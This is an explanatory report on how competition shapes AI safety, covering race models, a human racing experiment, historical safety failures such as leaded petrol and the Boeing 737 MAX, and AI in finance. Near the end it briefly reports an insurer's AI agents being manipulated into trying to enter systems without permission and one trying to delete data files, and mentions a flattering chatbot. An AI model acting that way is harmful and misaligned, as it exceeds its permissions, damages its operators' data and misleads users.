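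This works only if the firm can afford to pay, so the judgment-proof problem remains for the largest disasters.

A rival can undo the effect of well-designed liability. Suppose two firms share a market in which a safe system earns $100 million per period and an unsafe one loses $100 million. Each system has a 55% chance of being unsafe, and a period of testing would reveal whether it is. Releasing without testing loses $10 million on average, so the firms would make more money together if both waited.

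But if both systems turn out to be safe, a firm that releases alone will keep 80% of the market instead of 50%, which is worth an extra $30 million in the second period. If the two systems have similar flaws, with a correlation of 0.8, there is a 40% chance that both are safe, so the expected advantage is $12 million. This is more than the $10 million loss, so both firms release early and neither gets the advantage.

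If the flaws were unrelated, there would be only a 20% chance that both systems were safe, and the advantage would be worth about $6 million. A firm would not release early on its own. But if its rival released early, the two would split the first-period loss, so the firm would lose $5 million to gain an advantage worth about $6 million. Each firm would hurry only because it expected the other to. Choi and his co-authors call this a race driven by FOMO, the fear of missing out.

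Many AI products rely on the same few underlying models, so their flaws tend to be shared. If one firm's system is safe, its rival's usually will be too, which makes an early lead more valuable.

Correlation can also have the opposite effect. Suppose two systems share the same flaws, there is a 62% chance that they are unsafe, and tests catch only 70% of unsafe systems. An early release would give a firm just 55% of the market. With the same profits and losses as before, each firm could expect to earn about $7 million if both released early and $3 million if both waited. If only one released early, it could expect to lose $3 million, while its rival could expect to earn $17 million by learning from its experience for free, so both firms would wait.

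Waiting is a mistake here only from the firms' point of view, because their profits don't reflect most of the harm an unsafe system would do to the public. When that harm is large, Choi and his co-authors generally find that everyone is better off if neither firm releases early. They also assume that a firm can withdraw a dangerous system before it does any more damage, so their analysis doesn't cover irreversible harms such as an epidemic.

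### 18 months or 69 months

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to estimate how much competition speeds up AI development. In his model, three developers divide their computing power between customers, safety research and research on more capable models. They start with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and finish with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. When they race, this takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that limits all three at once, they would do best as a group by taking 69 months, with a 6% chance of catastrophe.

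Delay helps because safety research continues in the meantime and protects every later model. In Gan's calibration, a year of this research removes nearly two thirds of the danger at each remaining stage. But under the common rule, developers would put only 0.06% of their computing power into making models more capable, compared with 50% in the race. If the rule could delay them by at most a year, the chance of catastrophe would be at least 47%.

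Gan explains the difference by asking how much danger a month's delay has to remove before a developer will accept it. Under the common rule, the answer is 0.25% a month, which is simply the cost of getting paid later. For a racing developer it is

*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π* = 3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5 ≈ 8.3%.

*N* is the number of developers and *r* is the monthly cost of delay. The first part of the sum is three times as large as under the common rule because each of the three developers counts only a third of the danger its own speed adds. The rest of the sum comes from the contest for commercial leadership, where *κ* is how much each month's lead improves a developer's odds of winning and *π* is the prize's share of the industry's total potential gains. A developer a year ahead of two tied rivals has a 55% chance of winning the prize, compared with 33% if all three are tied.

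The contest's share of the danger depends on whether it is removed first. If the developers drew lots for the prize, they would take 55 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 12%, closing 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. If each developer first had to count all of the danger it adds, the chance would fall to 33%, and the contest would account for only the remaining 39% of the gap. Because the two causes multiply each other, neither figure is the true one. Gan averages the two shares and gets 65%, or 44% if the chance of catastrophe in the race is 25% instead of 75%.

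One careful developer would make a limited difference. If it slowed to the common rule's pace, its two rivals would cut their research from 50% of their computing power to 35%. The chance of catastrophe would be 57%, so the careful developer would reduce the risk about a quarter as much as the common rule could. The other two would still add danger and compete with each other. If all three promised to slow down, each would gain by breaking the promise.

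This is also why Gan thinks the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments from September 2026, will not slow the race. The accord sets no limit on speed, but its audits could still make AI safer by getting developers to do more safety research. If all three developers raised their safety research from 5% to 25% of computing power, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. They would also race harder, which would cancel part of the benefit. With the same amount of safety research under a common rule, the chance would be 4%.

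These results depend on the model's inputs, many of which Gan says he assumed. He took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that writes AI forecasts. He also assumed that racing developers would put half their computing power into research, and then adjusted the importance of the contest until they did. The model therefore can't be evidence that real developers race because of the contest. It does show that impatience and shared danger would be far too weak to produce such a race by themselves, since they account for only 0.75% of the 8.3%.

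The fit no longer holds if the race takes less than about 13 months or carries less than about a 12% chance of catastrophe. AI researchers surveyed put the risk at 5% to 10%, although they weren't asked about a race at full speed, which should be more dangerous. The case for delay also depends on developers learning something useful from safety research in the meantime. Otherwise, the racers would not slow down, and the common rule would not call for them to.

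### How people behave in a race

Mathematical models assume that competitors work out their best move, which real people often don't. An earlier model by Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, instead has players copy whoever is doing well. Careless players develop AI faster but may suffer a setback that costs them everything. If carelessness makes them 1.5 times as fast and the prize for finishing first is huge, the outcome depends on the risk of a setback. Below 33%, everyone is better off being careless. Above 78%, players learn to be careful on their own. Between those levels, they would all be better off being careful but drift into carelessness, and regulation improves matters only in this range.

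Fernández Domingos and Han tested a similar game on people in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026). Paired participants chose between safe and unsafe development in each round. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe one moved the player 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. The race had a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later one. When it ended, the player who was ahead won a prize, or the two shared it if they were level.

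The winner of a race risked a setback that wiped out the prize and everything earned along the way. The more often the winner had chosen unsafe development, the more likely a setback became, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. For example, a winner who had played unsafe in half the rounds of a race with a 60% maximum had a 30% chance of a setback. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which has language models play the same game, notes that both players build up risk but only the winner faces it.

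Before collecting the data, the researchers recorded their predictions that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was higher, and that each person's general attitude to risk would predict their choices. The results supported neither prediction. Participants played unsafely about as often at a maximum risk of 90% as at 60%, although the earlier model would have put those risks in different ranges. People who disliked risk in a separate test weren't noticeably more careful.

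Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in their main analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The clearest was that people tended to play unsafe just after their opponent did. In the fullest version of the analysis, their odds of playing unsafe were then about 1.8 times as high. People who started out unsafe also tended to stay that way.

The result in the paper's title is less certain. After a round in which both players had been safe, those who were further ahead were less likely to switch to unsafe play, but this effect only just reached statistical significance in one version of the analysis and missed it in another. Being ahead did not have the same effect on players who had just been unsafe. There is also a simpler explanation than fear, which is that losers never faced a setback, so a player who was well behind could collect the higher payments for unsafe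 play at little risk.

The experiment provides some evidence that people match a rival's recklessness, which is how a race to the bottom would begin. It can't show whether they would endanger others to win, because a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk. The researchers also found these patterns after their predictions had failed, so the patterns need another test with new participants.

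### When the models don't apply

Almost all of these models assume that safety slows a developer down. In Tsoy's model, safety attracts customers, so competition generally raises it. The race models then apply to the safety work that doesn't help a company compete, which probably includes testing for a one-in-a-million catastrophe. So competition could make AI products more reliable every year while developers neglect the rarest and worst failures.

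Han and colleagues' formulas suggest that developers can drift into carelessness against their common interest even when it makes them only slightly faster. If carelessness makes a developer 10% faster, this happens when the risk of a setback is between 9% and 70%, a wider range than for a 50% gain in speed. A small gain is enough because whoever finishes first gets the entire prize, even if the winning margin is tiny.

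It matters a great deal, then, whether the winner takes most of the market. Choi and colleagues give several reasons to think it does. A popular system collects data from its users that can improve the next version, and a developer with the best AI can use it to speed up its own research. Customers who have built their work around one system find it expensive to switch. Choi and colleagues also cite economists who think the data advantage may be weak when rivals can get similar data or when more data soon stops helping.

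Countries may gain less from winning an AI race than they expect. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects the prisoner's dilemma argument for an international race, partly because a country that won might not be able to dominate the losers. The value of a lead also affects both the speed of development and the chance of catastrophe in Gan's model. If a lead mattered half as much, the developers would take 29 months instead of 18, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 49%. If it mattered twice as much, they would take less than 15 months, and the chance would rise to 81%.

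The last assumption is that rivals can't make binding agreements. The two companies at the start of this section would both sign a contract to wait if a court would enforce it. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) examines a different promise, in which developers pledge to give away part of any enormous profit. This makes losing less painful, which reduces enmity in Armstrong's model. Suppose two developers know each other's capabilities, start with an enmity of 1 and pledge half the prize to causes they like fairly well. Their enmity falls to about 0.63, and the chance of disaster falls from 67% to 49%. The pledge could take effect only once everyone had signed, so nobody would have to go first. Collecting the money might be harder, because a company that won such a race could be powerful enough to ignore the courts.

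Sharing research would remove the reason to race without requiring any promise about profits. If every developer in Gan's model published its findings on making AI more capable as soon as it had them, none could get ahead and all would slow to the pace set by the common rule. But real companies publish late and keep their best ideas to themselves. Any findings they did publish would also reach foreign rivals, which Gan leaves out.

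Agreements might hold even without a court if developers kept competing in the same race and could punish one another for speeding up. Gan describes a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms race forever when the risk of disaster is low but not when it is high. Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide what their systems can do, a problem Armstrong and his co-authors noted even though they found that secrecy makes a race safer. A developer that can't see how close its rivals are may feel less pressure to cut corners, but it also can't check whether they are keeping their word.

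## Past industries in which gain and safety conflicted

Models of AI races explain why companies might take risks they would all rather avoid, but they can't show whether real managers take them. People who expect profit to override AI safety therefore often point to cases from older industries, such as leaded petrol, the Ford Pinto, the Boeing 737 MAX and the mortgage securities behind the 2008 financial crisis. In all four cases somebody saw the danger early, but the warnings failed for quite different reasons.

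### Leaded petrol

In December 1921, researchers at General Motors (GM) found that adding a few grams of tetraethyl lead to a gallon of petrol stopped engines from knocking, a fault in how fuel burns that limited the power of cars. Treating a gallon cost about a penny. In 1923 Thomas Midgley, who led the work, calculated that GM could capture 20% of the petrol market and earn 3 cents on each gallon, or about $36 million a year. These figures come from *Ethyl* (Kovarik, 2005), a history that draws on the companies' letters and memos.

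Doctors had known for centuries that lead was poisonous when GM developed tetraethyl lead as a gasoline additive. Scientists at Harvard, Yale and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology warned GM about the additive, and a chemist who had worked on it for years called it "a creeping and malicious poison". The US Public Health Service asked whether it might endanger the public. Thomas Midgley of GM replied in December 1922 that the company had considered the problem very seriously, "although no actual experimental data has been taken". Sales began in February 1923. That year one of the du Ponts, whose company made the additive, told his technical director to treat the work like a war order, because every day saved was a day's advantage over possible competitors.

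The first victims of leaded petrol were the workers who made its additive. In October 1924, men at a Standard Oil refinery in New Jersey began to hallucinate and turn violent. Kovarik counts seven deaths there and at least 12 at GM and DuPont plants, while The Conversation's *A century of tragedy* puts the figures at six and 11. DuPont engineers had visited the refinery a month earlier and thought its precautions "grossly inadequate". The companies blamed careless workers, and Midgley washed his hands in the additive at a press conference to show that it was safe. New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned sales of leaded petrol.

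At a Public Health Service conference in Washington on May 20, 1925, GM, DuPont and Standard Oil, by then partners in the Ethyl Corporation, argued that only lead could stop engines knocking. Their own papers contradict this. Midgley had written in 1922 that alcohol and benzene also reduced knocking. Frank Howard of Standard Oil compared the lead additive to a gift from heaven at the conference, but four months later he wrote privately that petrol blended with benzene was just as good or better. Kovarik gives less evidence about what it would have cost to supply every car with alcohol or benzene, so lead may still have been the cheapest option.

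A committee of seven experts then had about seven months to judge the risk. They studied a small number of garage and filling-station workers, and for everyone else they relied on an Ethyl laboratory test that made the lead in exhaust look negligible. Their *Report of Committee of Seven Recognized Authorities* (Howell, Chesley and colleagues, 1926) gave no grounds for a ban. But they warned that widespread use might create a greater hazard than any they had been able to study, and they wanted the research to continue.

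For the next 40 years the lead industry paid for most of that research. Its leading scientist, Robert Kehoe, was also Ethyl's medical director. He taught that some lead in the body was natural and that adults were not harmed by blood levels below 80 micrograms per decilitre. When the geochemist Clair Patterson reported in 1965 that the air of the northern hemisphere held 1,000 times its natural amount of lead, Kehoe called him "woefully ignorant". Patterson lost his research funding, though he turned out to be right.

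Health research and commercial interests both helped end leaded petrol in the United States. The Clean Air Act of 1970 forced car makers to cut other pollutants, and the best way to do that was a catalytic converter, which lead ruins. GM, which had sold its share of Ethyl in 1962, therefore had a commercial reason to want lead-free petrol. The Environmental Protection Agency ordered a gradual phase-out in 1973. Ethyl sued, won in 1974 and lost on appeal in 1976. The lead content of American petrol fell by more than 98% between 1970 and 1986, and the United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996, 73 years after it was first sold.

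In the mid-1970s, children under six had an average of 16.5 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood. By the early 1990s, American health authorities defined lead poisoning in children as anything above 10. By that standard, the average small child of the 1970s was poisoned, though no parent could have proved that Ethyl was responsible. Drivers got smoother engines and the companies got their 3 cents while strangers breathed the exhaust, which makes leaded petrol an unusually clear example of an externality.

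### The Ford Pinto

The Pinto owes its reputation largely to a memo. Mother Jones' *Benefits and Costs Relating to Fuel Leakage* (1977) reproduces a calculation in which Ford's analysts compared the cost of preventing fuel leaks with the value of the lives this would save:

Benefit = 180 deaths × $200,000 + 180 serious burns × $67,000 + 2,100 vehicles × $700 = $49.5 million

Cost = 12.5 million vehicles × $11 = $137 million

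According to "The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case" (1991), by the law professor Gary Schwartz, Ford's memo covered all American vehicles, used the regulators' own value for a life, and had nothing to do with what Ford might pay in lawsuits. Its heading refers to a test in which cars roll over, while the Pinto's problem was being hit from behind. It also counts far more vehicles than the 1.4 million Ford eventually recalled over the fault. Many people have still read the memo as Ford's decision to let Pinto owners burn because that was cheaper than fixing the car. A WardsAuto columnist who had repeated this version later corrected it using Schwartz's findings.

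The better evidence against Ford is in the California Court of Appeal's *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co* (1981). Ford began designing the Pinto in 1968 and wanted it to weigh no more than 2,000 pounds and cost no more than $2,000. The stylists' design forced the engineers to put the fuel tank behind the rear axle, with only 9 or 10 inches of space to absorb a crash. In Ford's tests at 21 miles per hour, the tank punctured and leaked. The results reached the executives who approved the car. Ford could have added a stronger rear structure, a smoother axle, a better bumper and more crush space for a total of $15.30 per car. Together, these changes would have made the tank safe in a typical collision at 34 to 38 miles per hour.

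In May 1972 a six-month-old Ford Pinto stalled on a California freeway and another car hit it at between 28 and 37 miles per hour. The driver, Lilly Gray, died of her burns. Her passenger, 13-year-old Richard Grimshaw, survived with severe injuries. A jury awarded him $125 million in punitive damages, meant to punish Ford rather than compensate him, and the trial judge cut this to $3.5 million. The appeal judges upheld the result. As is normal on appeal, they read the evidence in the way most favourable to the winning side, so their account of Ford's motives is harsh. It relies heavily on a former Ford executive who testified that top managers knew about the danger and chose to save the money.

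*Polishing up the Pinto* (Danley, 2005) reports figures from Schwartz, who did not find the Pinto especially deadly. Each year the Pinto had 7.0 fatal accidents involving fire per million cars, compared with 7.3 for small cars in general. Its overall death rate was 8.7% below the average for its class in 1975 and 4.7% below in 1976. It did worse on the fault at issue, with a rate of fatal fires after rear-end crashes of 2.74, compared with 2.24 for similar cars, though the comparison is rough because the Volkswagen Beetle had no fuel tank at the back. In 1973 crash tests by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a Pinto and its rival the Chevrolet Vega both leaked fuel after being hit at just under 40 miles per hour.

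Fixing the 1.4 million cars that Ford later recalled would have cost about $21 million, at $15.30 each. Anderson's *Road Kill* puts the number of deaths from fuel-tank fires in Pintos at 27. If the fix had prevented all of them, it would have cost about $790,000 per life saved, not counting the people who survived with burns. That is about four times the $200,000 in the memo, but less than half of what American transport regulators would spend to save a life today, after adjusting for inflation. Ford could have defended its decision not to make the fix by the official standards of the time, but it never told its customers that they were accepting this risk to save $15.30.

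In 1978 three people died after another rear-end collision, this time in Indiana, and prosecutors charged Ford with reckless homicide. Epstein, a law professor who wrote about the case in 1980, writes that feelings ran so high that Ford got the trial moved to another town. The jury acquitted the company. By then, under pressure from the federal road-safety agency, Ford had recalled the cars and fitted a plastic shield and a longer filler pipe.

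The Ford Pinto is weaker evidence that profit overrides safety than its reputation suggests. Although executives knew about a specific danger and saved money by accepting it, every cheap small car of the 1970s was dangerous. Fortune's *A radical look at auto safety* (2015) summarizes Malcolm Gladwell's argument that engineers see such compromises as inevitable.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's trouble began in December 2010, when Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its most popular jet with engines that burned less fuel. Airbus took more than 1,000 orders for it within a year. In July 2011 American Airlines, a loyal Boeing customer, agreed to buy hundreds of Airbus planes. Designing a new aircraft would have taken Boeing many years, so in August it decided to put larger engines on the 737, a design from the 1960s.

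The fullest account of what followed is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff after an 18-month investigation. The new engines were bigger and sat in a different place, which made the plane less stable in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that automatically pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. The plane had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor failed, the software could push the nose down repeatedly during normal flight.

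Boeing wanted pilots of the older 737 to be able to fly the MAX without expensive simulator training. This was a major selling point, and Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if its pilots needed the training. According to an email from June 2013, Boeing staff planned to describe MCAS as part of an existing system, partly to avoid affecting training. A Boeing employee whose job was to represent the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), agreed with the plan. Most pilots didn't know that MCAS existed.

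Boeing also had evidence that a malfunction could be deadly. In a simulator, one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to recognize and respond to MCAS activating by mistake, and considered the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that pilots will react within four seconds. Boeing was not required to share the result and didn't. In 2016 another employee, who represented the FAA, raised concerns inside Boeing about faulty sensor readings and repeated MCAS activation, but did not pass them on to the agency.

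On October 29, 2018, a Lion Air flight crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. The crew had counteracted MCAS more than 20 times. The same plane had nearly crashed the day before, but an extra pilot who happened to be in the cockpit recognized the problem and told the crew which switches would stop it. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in a similar way with 157 people on board. The two crashes killed 346 people, and a diver died during the search for bodies.

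Between the two crashes, the FAA let the profitable MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, even though the agency had learned that the plane was dangerous. In December 2018, an FAA analysis estimated that without a fix, the MAX would have about 15 fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. Officials may have thought they had time, because 15 crashes over several decades would be one every few years. The second crash came about three months after the analysis. China, the European Union and Canada grounded the MAX, and the United States followed on March 13, 2019.

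Levin (2020) reports in *Boeing crashes were the "horrific culmination" of multiple mistakes, House report says* that Boeing lost billions of dollars. The company's estimate had passed $18 billion by January 2020. Even if Boeing had owed the Southwest discount on 1,000 planes, the total would have been only $1 billion. Concealing MCAS was therefore terrible for shareholders as well as passengers, which suggests that the people responsible badly underestimated the chance of a crash. That doesn't clear them of overriding a concern, because they had a test result they could have taken seriously and commercial reasons not to look at it closely.

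### Mortgage securities before 2008

A lender that keeps a mortgage has a reason to check whether the borrower can repay it. Suppose a loan earns a $4,000 fee but has an expected default loss of $8,000. A lender that has to keep the loan would turn the borrower away. If it can sell the loan to a bank at full price, it keeps the fee, passes on the expected loss, and has the money to lend again. Many American lenders did this on a huge scale in the years before 2008. Banks bought the mortgages, pooled thousands of them, and sold investors securities that paid out as the borrowers repaid.

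Investors relied on rating agencies to tell them which of these securities were safe. In theory, risky mortgages can support a safe security. Suppose a bank pools 100 mortgages, each with a 10% chance of default, and sells a bond that loses money only if more than 30 borrowers default. If the defaults are independent, the chance of a loss is less than 1 in 100 million. But suppose there is a 5% chance that house prices fall across the country, and that each borrower would then have a 40% chance of defaulting. The average chance of default can still be 10%, but the bond now has about a 1 in 20 chance of losing money. The rating therefore depends almost entirely on how likely the agency thinks a nationwide fall is.

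The banks that created mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them. According to *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, a 2011 report by a Senate subcommittee, accurate ratings would have discouraged investors, slowed the creation of new securities and reduced the agencies' profits. The two largest agencies, Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P), each rated more than 10,000 mortgage securities in 2006 and 2007. Moody's revenue from rating mortgage securities and similar products rose from $199 million in 2000 to $887 million in 2006. Many banks, insurers and pension funds could legally hold only highly rated assets, so they wanted generous ratings too. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis* notes that most securities made from the riskier kinds of mortgage received an investment-grade rating.

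Insurance Journal (2011) reports that Senate investigators released internal documents showing that both rating agencies failed to heed their own warnings about the mortgage market. HousingWire's *Credit ratings agencies a ‘key cause’ of the financial crisis* quotes S&P's defence that it, like many others, had failed to predict how fast and how far the housing market would fall. These accounts are compatible, because analysts can know that loans are getting worse without expecting house prices to fall everywhere at once, and their employer had little reason to pay them to find out whether prices would.

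In July 2007 Chuck Prince, the chief executive of Citigroup, told the Financial Times that "as long as the music is playing, you've got to get up and dance". He was talking about loans for company takeovers, though people often quote him as if he also meant mortgages. He later testified that no bank could credibly have pulled out of that business alone. Henry Paulson, Treasury secretary at the time, recalled in his memoir that Prince had asked regulators whether they could order the banks to take less risk. If so, Prince saw himself as stuck in something like a prisoner's dilemma and wanted a rule for all banks to get him out.

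That same month, July 2007, Moody's and S&P began mass downgrades. They eventually cut most of their top ratings on mortgage securities to junk, and the market for the securities collapsed. Prince resigned in November. By the autumn of 2008 the crisis had spread through the whole financial system. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, millions of Americans lost their jobs, savings and homes, while the government put trillions of dollars into the financial system. The commission's majority called the agencies' failures "essential cogs in the wheel of financial destruction". Rusch's *Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission Issues Final Report* notes that four members dissented. The majority also blamed low interest rates, easy credit and weak regulation, so the agencies' incentives are only part of the explanation.

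### Four questions and four different answers

The questions that helped with OpenAI's launch of GPT-4o also separate these cases:

| | Leaded petrol | Ford Pinto | Boeing 737 MAX | Mortgage securities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who knew of the risk? | Executives knew lead was poisonous but had not tested the petrol's effect on the public | Executives had seen the failed crash tests | Some engineers and pilots; it is less clear what top managers understood | Analysts knew that loans were getting worse; few expected a nationwide collapse |
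| Who gained? | GM, DuPont and Standard Oil, and drivers | Ford, and buyers through a lower price | Boeing, and airlines that saved on training | Lenders, banks and rating agencies, and for a while borrowers |
| Who bore the harm? | Workers, then everyone who breathed exhaust | Ford's customers and their passengers | Passengers and crews, then Boeing's shareholders | Borrowers, investors, taxpayers and people who lost their jobs |
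| Would they have chosen differently without rivals or investors? | Probably not, since lead was so profitable | Unclear | Probably, since Airbus set the timetable | Some banks might have, but the fees rewarded volume anyway |

Greed alone is hard to use as a single explanation for the cases in the table. GM and its partners profited from a product that harmed outsiders, and having to pay for that harm would have changed their calculations. Boeing already faced enormous costs if its planes crashed, so higher costs might have achieved little unless they also made managers take the test results more seriously. Ford's executives seem to have understood the danger fairly well and put a low price on it.

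In the mortgage business, the people making decisions could profit even if their company later failed. A loan officer who earned a commission in 2005 didn't have to return it in 2008. Banks were therefore unlikely to learn caution from their losses, because those losses fell mainly on shareholders and, later, taxpayers.

### Choosing cases by how they ended

These four cases became famous because something went wrong, so they can't show how often companies override safety concerns. Suppose 1,000 companies each receive a serious warning about a product. If 50 ignore it and a tenth of those products cause a disaster, there will be five disasters. If 500 ignore it, there will be 50. A historian who studies only the disasters will find in both situations that every company ignored its warning, although the true rate is 5% in one and 50% in the other.

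Histories rarely include companies that listened to their engineers and delayed a launch, because no accident or lawsuit brought their records to light. This also distorts the evidence about warnings. After the Boeing crashes, investigators read 600,000 pages of records and found an employee who had been worried about a sensor. If they read as much about a plane that never crashed, they might find worried employees there too. Warnings are a sign of recklessness only if they are more common or more serious before disasters than before successes.

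The most famous safety scandals don't always involve the most dangerous products. Schwartz's figures show that the Volkswagen Beetle and one of the small Datsuns had much higher overall death rates than the Pinto, and Danley wonders why nobody wrote about "VW Madness". The Pinto became the standard example of corporate callousness because its case involved a vivid defect, a damaging memo and a badly burned child.

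To estimate how often companies override safety concerns, researchers would need to choose cases before knowing how they ended. They could, for example, list every car model that failed an internal crash test over ten years and count how many the makers fixed before sale. Companies rarely publish such records. Studies of share prices after accidents and recalls use many more cases, but they too include only cases where something went wrong.

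Four disasters can still disprove a general claim. Leaded petrol shows that a company may sell a product even after credible warnings that it might poison the public, and Boeing shows that a company with a great deal to lose is not always careful. The cases also show how safety concerns get lost, for instance when the seller pays for the safety research, though not how often this happens.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

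The AI industry most resembles these earlier industries in who controls the evidence about safety. Ethyl employed the leading expert on lead, Boeing's own staff did part of the regulator's work, and banks paid the agencies that rated their securities. AI developers design and run many of the tests on their own models, and they often decide which outsiders may examine them. An auditor who depends on a developer for access or fees has some of the same reasons to report favorably that the rating agencies had.

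Boeing's competition with Airbus also looks similar to competition among AI developers. Boeing rushed out a modified aircraft to compete with Airbus, its one close rival, and its staff had reasons not to mention problems that would delay it. OpenAI's managers were under similar pressure when they told staff in October 2025 that competition had never been greater. But Boeing's customers were airlines that planned their fleets years ahead and found it expensive to change supplier. Many chatbot users can switch in an afternoon, so an AI developer may lose customers faster if it delays a product or if the product visibly fails.

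The comparison with AI is less exact because AI products can be changed and distributed much faster. Removing lead from American petrol took 73 years and returning the MAX to service in the United States took 20 months, whereas OpenAI withdrew its flattering chatbot within days. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can correct a fault for every user at once, which Ford could not do for 1.4 million cars. But a fault can also reach hundreds of millions of people before anyone has studied it. Ethyl's critics sent their first letters two years before the deaths in New Jersey, and even that was not enough time to prevent them.

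How easily a company can undo a mistake depends on the kind of AI system. It can withdraw a chatbot, but once it has published a model's weights (the numbers that make the model work), it can't recall other people's copies. Published weights are more like the lead that remains in city soil decades after the ban. None of the four industries could have caused a disaster that left nobody to learn from it, so they offer little guidance about the most extreme risks.

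Harms from AI also differ in how easily people can trace them. Investigators connected the 737 MAX crashes within days because the flight data looked so similar. Logs from an AI agent that broke into a hospital's computers might provide comparable evidence, if its developer kept them and handed them over. Harm from a chatbot that worsens delusions is harder to trace, like lead poisoning, because it is spread across many people, some of whom would have become ill anyway. Researchers might need years of data from outside the company to separate the chatbot's effect from other causes.

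The heads of several AI companies have said openly that their technology could be catastrophic, whereas Midgley insisted in public that leaded petrol was safe and Boeing concealed MCAS. The AI leaders' warnings make it easier for governments to act before a disaster, and will make it harder for the companies to plead ignorance afterwards. If the companies release something they believe is dangerous, that will fit the definition of an override better than most of what happened at Ford or Boeing.

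## AI that trades, lends and invests

Financial firms have earned money from automated systems for decades, and some of those systems have failed publicly, losing large sums within minutes. Finance is therefore a more direct test of whether people will switch off a profitable machine than petrol or aircraft. Exchanges also record every order they receive, so researchers can study ordinary days as well as disasters.

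A trading firm whose software goes wrong may lose only its own money. The larger worry is systemic risk, where one failure spreads through the financial system. If the firm has to sell quickly and prices fall, people who never dealt with it also lose money, so systemic risk is an externality.

### What the systems do now

Older trading software follows fixed rules that a programmer wrote. A rule might be to sell an amount equal to 9% of the last minute's trading, and the software will do that even when the rule suits market conditions badly. A learning system works out its own rules from data. An agent built on a language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, can read the news and use other software to prepare a trade.

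IOSCO's *Artificial Intelligence in Capital Markets* (2025), a study by the international body of securities regulators, describes a learning system at the American stock exchange Nasdaq that controls how long certain orders wait before they can trade. Every 30 seconds, the system uses more than 140 pieces of data to determine whether to change the wait, which is usually between 0.25 and 2.5 milliseconds. As a safeguard, Nasdaq fixes the wait at 12 milliseconds when the market is at its most volatile.

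It is hard to tell how common such systems are. In IOSCO's surveys, 63% of regulators and similar bodies said that firms in their markets used AI for algorithmic trading or soon might, but under 8% of industry respondents said the same about themselves. Both figures can be right, since a regulator can answer yes because of one large trading firm. Complex models are also too slow for much of the fastest trading.

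Firms have mostly not used language models to make the final decision to trade. In *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities, found little evidence of generative AI trading entirely on its own. Firms were exploring agents that scan the news, suggest trades and prepare orders.

Lenders have gone further, and some banks use learning systems to approve or decline applications for credit cards and car loans. One large regional bank told the Board that in 2022 its system identified over 95% of the small-business loans that went bad, at least three months before the borrowers had trouble paying. The bank also said that over 80% of the borrowers the system identified as at risk avoided default, but this figure is hard to interpret because some of them might have paid anyway.

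A lending system's mistakes can also go unnoticed. If it wrongly turns down people from one neighbourhood, the bank never finds out that they would have repaid, so it sees no reason in its data to change the system. Each wrong refusal loses the bank a little interest, but it may prevent the applicant from buying a house.

In asset management, automated advisers build portfolios for clients and adjust them as prices move. IOSCO points out that a system nobody fully understands might recommend whatever earns the firm most.

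Competition is one reason firms adopt these systems, and IOSCO found that some firms saw a risk in not adopting AI quickly enough. But firms also hold back. According to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*, JPMorgan planned to use agents that could run for hours on their own during 2026, but its chief analytics officer said that longer-running ones weren't ready because of security concerns. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) reports that a large life insurer found in testing that people could manipulate its agents into trying to enter systems without permission, and that one agent tried to delete data files. Both firms had selfish reasons to be careful, since the stolen or deleted data would have been their own.

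### A race worth $5 billion a year

Futures contracts on the S&P 500 trade in Chicago, and a fund that holds the same shares trades in New York. When the price jumps in one city, the trader whose order reaches the other city first can buy at the old price. In 2010 Spread Networks opened a cable between the two cities that cost about $300 million and cut a message's round trip from 16 milliseconds to 13.

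*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) argues that spending on trading speed is mostly waste. Suppose ten equally fast firms trade a share, and one of them has offered to sell it at $100. News then raises the share's value to $100.10. The seller rushes to cancel its offer while the other nine rush to accept it, so the seller loses nine times out of ten. It makes up for these losses by charging ordinary investors slightly more on every trade.

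A trading firm that buys a faster connection has an advantage only until its competitors buy one too. After that, they have all spent money and none has gained on the others. Budish and his co-authors found that as firms competed on speed, the time a price gap between Chicago and New York typically lasted fell from 97 thousandths of a second in 2005 to 7 in 2011, but each gap was still worth about as much. They proposed that exchanges collect orders and match them in batches, for example every tenth of a second, so that being a millionth of a second faster would hardly ever matter.

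Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill later measured the races directly in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (2022). They used the London Stock Exchange's message records, which show who lost because they include failed attempts as well as the successful orders found in ordinary market data. A typical large company's shares had about one race a minute, most often lasting 5 to 10 millionths of a second. Races made up about 20% of all trading, and six firms accounted for more than 80% of the wins and losses.

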